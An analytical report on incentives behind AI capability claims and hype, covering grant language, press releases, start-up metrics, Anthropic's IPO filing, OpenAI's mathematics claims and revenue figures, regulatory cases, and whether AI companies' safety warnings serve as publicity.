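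In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted 139 promotional words in 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark that accepted about 17% of them. The typical proposal had one promotional word in every hundred. One additional promotional word per hundred was associated with about 46% higher odds of funding, after adjusting for the applicant's record and other differences. The predicted chance of success rose from 11% for proposals with the fewest promotional words to 21% for those with the most. A smaller set of proposals to two American government funders showed a similar pattern.

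The promotional words may have been partly deserved. Peng and colleagues also scored how unusual each proposal's combination of references was, and the more promotional proposals tended to be more original by this measure. But more original proposals were not more likely to be funded, so originality alone is unlikely to explain why promotional words were associated with success. The words might still be a sign of something else that reviewers value, such as the applicant's confidence or writing skill.

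Sponsors may have encouraged the change. In a follow-up, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, searched 16,495 NIH calls for applications. They found 138 of the 139 adjectives, and the words were 41% more common in 2020 than in 1992. An applicant who answers a call for "transformative" research will naturally describe the project as transformative. The habit seems to extend to published results. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, found that 133 of the adjectives had become more common in journal abstracts that reported NIH-funded research.

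These studies are consistent with rivals escalating their claims. Once nearly every applicant calls their work novel, one who leaves the word out may look less ambitious, so even a modest applicant has a reason to use it. But the studies do not track individual researchers from grant to grant, so they cannot show that anyone promised more after failing, as Moravec remembered researchers doing.

### Press offices and journalists

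People often blame reporters for exaggerated science news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tested this by comparing 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

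| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claiming a cause when the study found only a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying results from animals, cells or simulations to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases, which universities normally issue only with the scientists' approval. The study could not prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news, because some papers may be easy for both press officers and reporters to overstate. It also measured exaggeration against the papers, which can themselves be exaggerated.

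Exaggeration did not clearly win more coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The numbers were too small to rule out a real benefit, and Sumner and colleagues could not see how the same release would have done with more careful wording. Still, the reward that scientists and press officers were responding to may have been smaller than they thought. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that exaggerated claims about causes became less common after the 2014 study. The 2014 study may not have caused the fall, but press offices were evidently able to exaggerate less.

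In AI's early publicity, the Navy itself promoted the perceptron, whereas Shakey's researchers blamed the reporter for the claims about the robot in *Life*.

### AI researchers and start-ups

Sociologists who study expectations treat promises as part of how a technology develops. In their simplest model, the hype-disappointment cycle, early claims bring in money and allies, supporters withdraw when the technology falls short, and interest recovers as the technology slowly improves. For the 2016 master's dissertation *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, Work interviewed 12 researchers and found that many saw their own field this way. One older academic who had lived through an earlier crash wondered how to "soften the landing" after the next one. Work also notes that the pattern in case studies is messier, and one group's disappointment does not always lead others to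 withdraw.

Hype can also change who works in a field. In a 1990 survey of more than 700 neural network researchers, those who had joined during a wave of hype gave more weight to recent successes, available funding and financial rewards than those who had joined before it. The earlier group was more likely to stress the intellectual appeal of the subject. This is another selection effect, since hype draws in people who respond to promises. The newcomers could still be sincere, and many probably joined because they believed the good news.

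Some overstatement begins with how researchers test their systems. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) points out that developers often measure a system on a standard set of test questions and then describe the result as a general ability, such as "reasoning". Thais also describes a "novelty trap", in which plentiful money and short deadlines reward researchers for exaggerating how fast and original their work is. In one example much closer to fraud, the Chinese company Baidu cheated on a well-known image-recognition test and used the results in its marketing.

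*Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on start-ups, based on interviews with 23 people at 20 young American AI companies. Many of them called "AI" a buzzword with no precise meaning and were annoyed by competitors who used it loosely. They admitted to using it loosely too, because they thought investors and customers expected it. They said that inside their companies they chose data carefully and tested their systems properly. This is close to strategic misstatement, although it is mostly about a label. The interviewees may also have overstated their rigour, and few could name a specific benefit from the label.

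Investors also had incentives. One founder said junior staff at investment firms feared missing a company that later made a fortune. Another recalled investors who wanted publicity so the company could raise its next round at a higher valuation, although the business needed to grow slowly. Some founders avoided such investors and instead raised money from the public in small amounts.

Founders could also mislead with accurate numbers. One interviewee said the company had to report accuracy of at least 90%. If the right answer was among the system's top three guesses less than 90% of the time, the company could instead report how often it was among the top five. "Just people seeing a 9, they don't even think about what it's measuring," the interviewee said.

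Another founder had trained and tested a system on varied data so that it would work in more places. Competitors used more uniform data and reported higher accuracy, so this founder's company looked worse in direct comparisons. An investor who relied on the headline figures would have chosen a competitor, even if every company had reported its results correctly.

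## Capability claims by AI companies and investors today

Executives of the largest AI companies gain when people believe large claims, as did the start-up founders who chose flattering accuracy figures, but the executives have far more at stake. They also face checks that DARPA's managers never did: customers can stop paying, outsiders can test some claims within hours, and investors can sue over false statements.

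### Who pays, and how much

| | ARPA in the 1960s | Strategic Computing and expert systems in the 1980s | Leading AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly one defence agency | DARPA, and companies that bought expert systems or invested in them | Customers, private investors, business partners and the stock market |
| How much | Reportedly more than the rest of the world combined | About $1 billion over ten years for Strategic Computing, and about $1 billion of investment in 1985 alone | $65 billion in one private funding round and $81 billion in one share offering |
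| When results are due | No firm date | Dated milestones up to ten years ahead | Financial results every quarter, and new models several times a year |
| What follows an overclaim | Very little for years | Cancelled projects and failed firms, but almost no penalty for DARPA | Lost customers, a lower share price, and lawsuits over false statements of fact |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, held an $81 billion initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, in November 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. At that valuation, a 1% change in the share price was worth $17.5 billion, more than Anthropic's $17 billion revenue for the whole third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s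 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Shareholders therefore have a large financial stake in opinions about the company's future.

Anthropic's operating expenses in that quarter were $17.5 billion, so about every five days it spent as much as the whole Strategic Computing program cost, or about every two weeks after adjusting for inflation. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company can pay only if its sales grow a great deal, so its executives have a strong reason to keep investors confident.

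But the same commitments are evidence that the executives believe in that growth, because a company that privately expected AI to stall would be foolish to sign such contracts. Like McCarthy's chess bet, the contracts put money behind a prediction, though they are weaker evidence than the bet if Anthropic can renegotiate them or if its shareholders would bear most of the loss.

### Recruits, chip buyers and governments

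AI companies also compete for a small number of skilled researchers, who want to work where they expect the important discoveries. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, research director of OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, wrote to Elon Musk and its other leaders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the best strategy for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 during its dispute with Musk. Its leaders may have had other reasons to value openness, but they knew that a public commitment to it helped them hire.

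Chip makers gain when their customers expect to want more computing. Nvidia, which sells most of the processors used for AI, benefits from that expectation whichever laboratory succeeds and even if AGI does not arrive soon. In August 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that the world would spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. Such a forecast can help bring about the spending, because a company that expects its rivals to buy chips may decide it must buy them too.

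When companies seek political support, they use an argument much like the one about Japan in the 1980s. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers had free use of copyrighted data and American companies did not. It also asked for relief from state AI laws. OpenAI would have gained from both the data access and the relief. But the rivalry was much less speculative than the one Feigenbaum described, because Chinese companies had already released models that competed with American ones, while Japan in 1983 had little more than a plan.

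### What Anthropic had to disclose

Executives can speak more loosely in interviews than in a prospectus, which a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the American public. Buyers can sue over an important false statement or omission in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by companies already on the stock market, but not those made in an initial public offering.

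These rules affect what companies publish even before they sell shares. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a draft prospectus, it added almost nothing except that it had not yet set a price or number of shares. It did not mention its models or prospects.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus showed quarterly revenue growth slowing from about 144% to about 47%, price cuts and discounts costing the company about $600 million, and an operating profit of $974 million turning into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic also gave a more favourable "adjusted" margin of 15%, which left out pay in shares and some charges for matching employees' donations. Readers could compare this margin with the less favourable figures, which is rarely possible when a company leaks one favourable number.

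A company's claim can turn out to be true even when there was good reason to doubt it, as Anthropic's second-quarter profit shows. In October, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, warned readers not to rely on Anthropic's reported claim of an operating profit, because the figures had left out pay in shares. The November filing shows that Anthropic made an operating profit that quarter even with pay in shares included.

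*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes the company's statement in the prospectus that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research. Executives have often made this claim in interviews, where they risk little by making it. It deserves more weight in a prospectus because a shareholder could sue if it were false. However, it appears as part of a warning that misaligned models could damage that work, and "a large and growing share" is too vague to check precisely.

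The law also encourages companies to describe dangers at length. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that nearly a third of the filing concerned risks, but also cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who said that companies going public commonly list a great many. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the company told the public much less about risks to everyone else. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic had played down the danger to sound like a normal company. He also concluded that its main business plan was "closing the loop", meaning that AI would develop better AI, and that it told investors it would otherwise lose to its rivals. If he is right, Anthropic's business plan depends on a bold idea that I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s.

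Anthropic shareholders who feel misled can sue or sell their shares, but they will find it hard to replace the management. According to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. This arrangement protects the founders from shareholders who want quick profits as well as from those who think the founders promised too much.

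### What an investment shows about belief

An investor can have an excellent reason to back a company they think will probably fail. Suppose an investor expects to receive 20 times the original stake if a company succeeds and nothing if it fails. The investment makes money on average if the chance of success is above 5%. Having invested, they may praise the company in public as though success were likely. A large investment therefore doesn't prove that the investor believes the company's claims, though people often treat it as proof.

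An investor can also profit when other people's opinion of a company improves, whether or not the company's forecasts are right. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round in May 2026, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that demand was so intense that people worried dishonest sellers would exploit the fear of missing out. Anyone who bought in that round had a large paper profit six months later, long before Anthropic could show that it would meet its spending commitments. Fund managers have a further incentive, since they usually invest other people's money and collect a yearly fee even if the fund does badly.

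Some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which planned to fill its data centres with Nvidia's chips. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chip maker $3 billion to make. The chip maker has in effect exchanged $3 billion of goods for shares priced at $10 billion. If it could not have sold those chips to anyone else, it profits even if the shares are worth only $4 billion. Anthropic created a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", so those holdings may not be independent endorsements.

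An investment is better evidence when investors use their own money, cannot sell soon and get nothing else from the deal. Even then, it shows only that they expect profits, which could come from ordinary software sales without AGI.

Short sellers have the opposite incentive. They borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply, so they gain if others become more pessimistic. Other pessimists buy put options, which rise in value when a share falls. The best-known pessimist about AI is Michael Burry, the fund manager who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2025 his fund disclosed put options on Nvidia and on the software company Palantir. The Palantir options covered shares worth $912 million, and news stories reported that figure as the size of his bet. Burry said he had paid $9.2 million for the options, about 1% of the reported amount.

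Burry also argued that large technology companies were overstating profits by overestimating how long their chips would last. If a company pays $30 billion for chips and expects them to last three years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If it expects six years, the yearly cost falls to $5 billion and its reported profit rises by $5 billion. Nvidia disputed his argument. Both sides had money at stake, but others can test the argument by finding out how long the chips stay useful.

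### The critics' case

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna give the most sweeping version of the incentive explanation in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a loose collection of automation products. In their view, chatbots produce plausible text without understanding it, and talk of thinking machines helps companies raise money and justify replacing workers with systems that do the job worse.

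In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered generative AI, which produces text and images, useful though often oversold. But they found that software marketed as predicting things such as who will commit a crime or succeed in a job often did not work and perhaps could not. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that even very capable AI would take decades to transform the economy, because organisations change slowly.

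Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has focused on technical limits. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that neural networks would remain unreliable no matter how much data and computing power companies gave them, and that they needed to be combined with explicit rules and symbols.

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) suggested that many researchers shared some of these doubts. The survey, part of the association's 2025 report on the future of AI research, had 475 respondents, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 79% disagreed that public perception of AI's abilities matched reality.

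It is easy to read too much into the second figure, because only about 36% of the respondents answered that part of the survey, and people annoyed by hype may have been more likely to do so. Respondents were also asked about general perceptions, which journalists and users help to form, not about any company's statements. They had interests too, since academics who work on other methods have reasons to hope that scaling will fail, and most universities cannot afford to compete at it.

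Events since then have weakened the critics' technical case more than their case about incentives. OpenAI's 2026 results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the view that progress had hit a wall, and a proof can be correct whether or not the model "understands" the theorem. Marcus can reply that companies now combine neural networks with tools such as proof checkers, which is close to what he recommended. Anthropic's revenue shows that customers find the products worth paying for, which would be surprising if AI were mainly a con. But revenue today does not settle how quickly the rest of the economy will change, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's point.

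### From ten Erdős problems to 722 manuscripts

In October 2025, OpenAI staff made one of the most embarrassing AI claims of recent years, about questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which remain unsolved. OpenAI staff have also made some of the best-supported AI claims in recent years.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. It began with a modest post about GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model. The mathematician Mark Sellke followed with a post that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers echoed the claim.

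Fortune (2025) reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. Bloom had listed the problems as open because he did not know of those papers. Weil deleted his post.

Carelessness, helped by wishful thinking, explains this hype better than deliberate lying does. A lie would have been foolish, because Bloom could refute it at once and anyone who knew how the website worked could have predicted that he would. Almost everyone at OpenAI would have been pleased by the news, so nobody had much reason to check whether "listed as open" meant "unsolved". An accurate post would also have done OpenAI no harm, since finding forgotten solutions in old papers was useful in itself.

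On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they covered 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction.

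Many of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) puts the share at around 45%, with none of the three withdrawn papers among them. A social-media post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena as finding that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, so saying that 45% of the papers have machine-checked main results would overstate the company's own claims.

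OpenAI also disclosed how many attempts had failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported results on roughly one in eleven. Even if every result was correct, a reader who saw only the 372 successes might have thought the model could solve almost anything.

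OpenAI had prepared more carefully than in 2025. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study and set up procedures for revising the papers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, quotes the advising mathematicians, who described the release as "the beginning, not the completion".

OpenAI had just as much to gain from impressive mathematics in 2026 as in 2025, and probably more, since it was trying to raise money at the time. Its incentives therefore cannot explain why the 2025 Erdős claim was discredited within days while the 2026 claim mostly held up. The model had changed, and so had the amount of evidence OpenAI supplied. Anyone who had learned from the Erdős episode to ignore OpenAI's claims about mathematics would have missed the much larger result a year later.

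### The missing $20 billion

OpenAI had to explain a revenue figure two days after it released the manuscripts. In September 2026, news outlets reported that its annualised revenue, which usually means one month's sales multiplied by twelve, was $70 billion. In October, documents for its investors gave a figure close to $50 billion.

The gap arose mainly because the two companies count sales through partners differently. As Mills explains, if a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on each company's role in the sale. Sources told Mills that OpenAI's figure had been raised to $70 billion because investors wanted to compare it directly with Anthropic's.

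It is not clear how far OpenAI misled anyone. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes the earlier figure to the company. If OpenAI told investors how it had calculated the number and reporters left that out, they amplified an accurate but unusual measure. If OpenAI let investors assume that $70 billion was its ordinary revenue, the claim was closer to strategic misstatement. The timing gave OpenAI a motive to present a high figure. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that the company was then negotiating to raise money at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion and had postponed its IPO. The larger figure lasted only a few weeks, until OpenAI's backers received documents with the smaller one.

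### What regulators have punished

American regulators have brought cases over false claims about AI, but mostly claims about simple facts. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000. Delphia had said that it used machine learning on its clients' data when it did not. That September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether the service was as good as a human lawyer. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when tests had found it 53% accurate on general text.

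In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger with fraud. Saniger had founded Nate, a shopping app that raised more than $42 million. Prosecutors alleged that he told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed them by hand and the rate of automation was effectively zero.

In each of these cases, investigators could compare a statement about an existing product with what the product did. They cannot yet check a prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030, and to punish the person who made it, they would need evidence that he did not believe it. Executives therefore risk more by exaggerating this year's accuracy than by exaggerating what their systems will do in five years, and they risk least by being vaguely enthusiastic. The law may encourage them to hype the distant future instead of their current products.

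### Private records in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI gave outsiders a rare chance to compare what AI executives say in public with what they write in private. Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable purpose for profit. The three-week trial in the spring of 2026 exposed emails, diary entries and text messages (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

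The court did not decide who had been honest. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury's verdict was advisory and that the claims failed because Musk had brought them too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the case, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Two weeks into the trial, a Bloomberg Law columnist had seen no "smoking-gun document" on either side (*Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility*, 2026).

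The emails are more useful than the verdict for judging sincerity. In September 2017, when the founders were arguing over who should run a proposed for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that his plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They were not trying to impress the public, and their objection risked losing their largest donor. People who privately thought AGI was a sales pitch would be unlikely to have argued over who would control it. Like Simon's private remarks about thinking machines, however, the email contains no date, so it is evidence only that they expected AGI at some point.

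Other emails show the founders managing appearances. In November 2015, Altman and Brockman were planning to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a much larger sum "to avoid sounding hopeless" and suggested $1 billion, promising to cover whatever others did not give. The next month, OpenAI announced commitments of $1 billion, which may have been true at the time because of Musk's promise. OpenAI later said that the non-profit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

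Brockman's journal is the closest thing in the record to an admission. In late 2017 he wrote that it would be a lie to say the founders were committed to the non-profit if they turned it into a business three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal out of context and that Musk himself had agreed to a for-profit structure. Either way, the passage is about OpenAI's legal form and does not show that Brockman doubted what OpenAI said about its technology.

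Private statements can also be wrong or self-interested. In December 2018 Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, told its leaders by email that without a dramatic change their chance of remaining relevant beside Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said they would need billions of dollars a year immediately. He was wrong about the odds, unless the billions that Microsoft later invested count as the dramatic change. Earlier that year he had also proposed that OpenAI attach itself to his car company, Tesla, and his pessimism had supported that proposal. He was largely right about the money, and Altman agreed with him. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, observes that the trial made clear that both men thought building AI would take enormous sums. The founders seem to have believed in the technology first and then looked for the money they thought it required, much as Kahn did at DARPA.

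### DeepMind's two accounts of faster research

Anthropic hopes that AI will speed up the development of better AI. In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up of this kind, according to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide the work or contribute to it. The laboratory's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind credited this to more computing power and a larger investment by the organisation.

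On 29 November The News International reported on an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's senior leaders. He said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

A cynic would say the two accounts differed because their audiences did. DeepMind published the October finding with measurements that specialists could question, while Kavukcuoglu spoke to a reporter when investors and recruits wanted to hear about rapid progress. Cooper similarly changed his pitch for Strategic Computing between computer scientists and Congress. But the cautious account also served DeepMind's interests, because governments and the public were worried about AI that improves itself, and a company that reports no speed-up gives them less reason to intervene.

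The two accounts may also be compatible. AI could contribute to every new model without speeding up overall progress, for instance if its help only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Calling AI "a major factor" in a gain is a weaker claim than saying that progress has measurably accelerated. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing work done after the October measurements. If DeepMind recalculated its capability index with the same method, outsiders could see whether the trend had changed instead of guessing which audience had received the more candid account.

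## Whether warnings of danger are a form of publicity

On 30 November 2026, the day after Kavukcuoglu's interview appeared, leaders of the largest AI companies asked governments to restrain their own industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed laws that would let the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) concluded that perhaps people should believe these leaders.

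Warnings about AI can also be hype. Anyone who says that AI might escape human control implies that it is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful, and that claim can go as far beyond the evidence as any promise of its benefits.

### How a warning could pay

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the hype it attacks. In a passage that House of Ethics quotes, he wrote that such critics "retain the picture of extraordinary change but focus instead on negative problems". For example, if a salesman says a program will soon do all office work and make everyone rich, a critic who replies that it will make everyone poor has accepted, without checking, that the program will do all that work.

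Vinsel wrote about outside critics, but Vice applied the idea to sellers, remarking that people predict ruin "when they're selling something". A seller has less excuse than a critic for an unfounded warning, because it can test its product before warning the public.

The essay *AGI Hype* argues that warnings about the future may also distract lawmakers from the present. If governments concentrate on AGI and it never arrives, companies can sell ordinary AI with few rules on copyright, transparency or concentrated power. If AGI does arrive, today's business models probably collapse anyway, so those rules matter less to profits. A company therefore gains by talking about AGI, whatever it believes. The essay acknowledges that nobody can produce evidence of what executives intend.

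Amodei's proposals would affect companies' current business, although this argument assumes that rules aimed at distant dangers would not. The proposals include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators with roughly the access of employees. They would apply to the next leading model that any company trained, but none of them deals with copyright.

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a different accusation: that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it, but Sacks meant that Anthropic was using fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called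 the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Sacks explained the mechanism more fully in November 2026, when he said that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan. If complying with a law cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would take in that much in less than an hour and a half at its rate of sales in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up with sales of $20 million would have to spend half its revenue on compliance.

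Lawmakers can exempt small companies. A bill that Sacks attributed to Anthropic covered only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his answer that this threshold would eventually catch much smaller firms. He is right about any fixed threshold. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million today will cost $10 million in four years. But Congress could meet this objection by raising the threshold over time.

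Other parts of Amodei's plan fit the accusation badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even when they obey the rules. A company seeking protection would normally ask for a single national law and a shield against lawsuits. Sacks also has an interest of his own, because he comes from an industry that profits when start-ups do well.

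Sacks had a stronger point in September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for relief from competition law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Limits that apply to every company help the leader keep its lead. Slowing down alone puts that lead at risk, so it is a better sign that a company believes its own warnings than a call for shared limits.

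### Reasons to keep quiet

Warnings can also harm the company that issues them. Calling a product dangerous invites regulation, and after an accident a lawyer could quote the warning to prove that the company knew of the risk. Warnings have not reliably won support in government either. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as a growing political liability.

So far, warning of danger has brought AI companies little new regulation. VandeHei and Allen observe that no new laws had passed eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. A company that expects Congress to do nothing can demand strict laws without expecting to be bound by them.

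The largest technology companies have mostly played down fears of AI, which they presumably would not do if fear sold it. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. But fear may help a laboratory more than a chip maker, because laboratories compete for researchers who care about safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for.

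The warnings are also older than the companies. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before he helped found Anthropic. Nobody at these companies invented the danger to sell a product, but they could still have found an old belief useful, as Altman may have when he wanted Elon Musk's support, since Musk shared the fear. Groups with nothing to sell also give such warnings, including the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

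### What makes a signal costly

Readers can test a warning by asking what the speaker gave up to act on it. The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of costly signals in 1973, using education as his example. An employer can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would find the degree too hard to be worth the effort.

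Suppose that delaying a product and calling it dangerous would cost a company $500 million in sales and bring it publicity worth $300 million. A company that sees no danger would lose $200 million by delaying, so it would not delay. A company that expects the delay to prevent harm worth more than $200 million to it would delay, so the delay shows that it believes its warning. If the publicity were worth $600 million, both companies would delay and nobody could tell them apart.

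A reversible act is weaker evidence than a permanent one that a company believes its own warning, because the company can end its losses whenever it likes. A company that did not believe the warning could hold back a product while the story was in the news, then release it once customers became impatient.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of fairly coherent English. It withheld the full model, saying people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk. It published a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August.

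In February 2019, newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a language model, GPT-2, that was too dangerous to release. OpenAI had more mildly called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, but it had also shown the model to reporters in advance. Some researchers accused it of seeking headlines. It had reasons to want them, since it set up a for-profit company that March and secured a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in July.

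OpenAI had been considering secrecy since at least 2016, when Sutskever wrote about it in an email. In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI said it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. The decision on GPT-2 followed this policy, although secrecy can protect a commercial advantage as well as the public.

Withholding GPT-2 was only weak evidence that OpenAI believed its own warning, because the company was not selling the model and so gave up no sales. OpenAI released the full version in November 2019, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers from Brown University had built and published a copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

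If OpenAI sincerely feared a flood of fake news from GPT-2, it was wrong about that model. Its caution may still have been reasonable, since nobody could be sure beforehand, and people did use later, better models to write spam and fake articles.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, and Clark was then OpenAI's policy director. On 7 April 2026 their new company, Anthropic, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the general public. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, including every major operating system and web browser. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their programs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff worried most about the model's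 ability to turn such flaws into complete attacks.

The announcement suited Anthropic, which was reportedly preparing its IPO. Investors valued the company at around $380 billion at the time. Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that holding the model back could benefit the company in the long run. Some critics suspected that the model was not ready for release, and that the warning let Anthropic build interest in it anyway.

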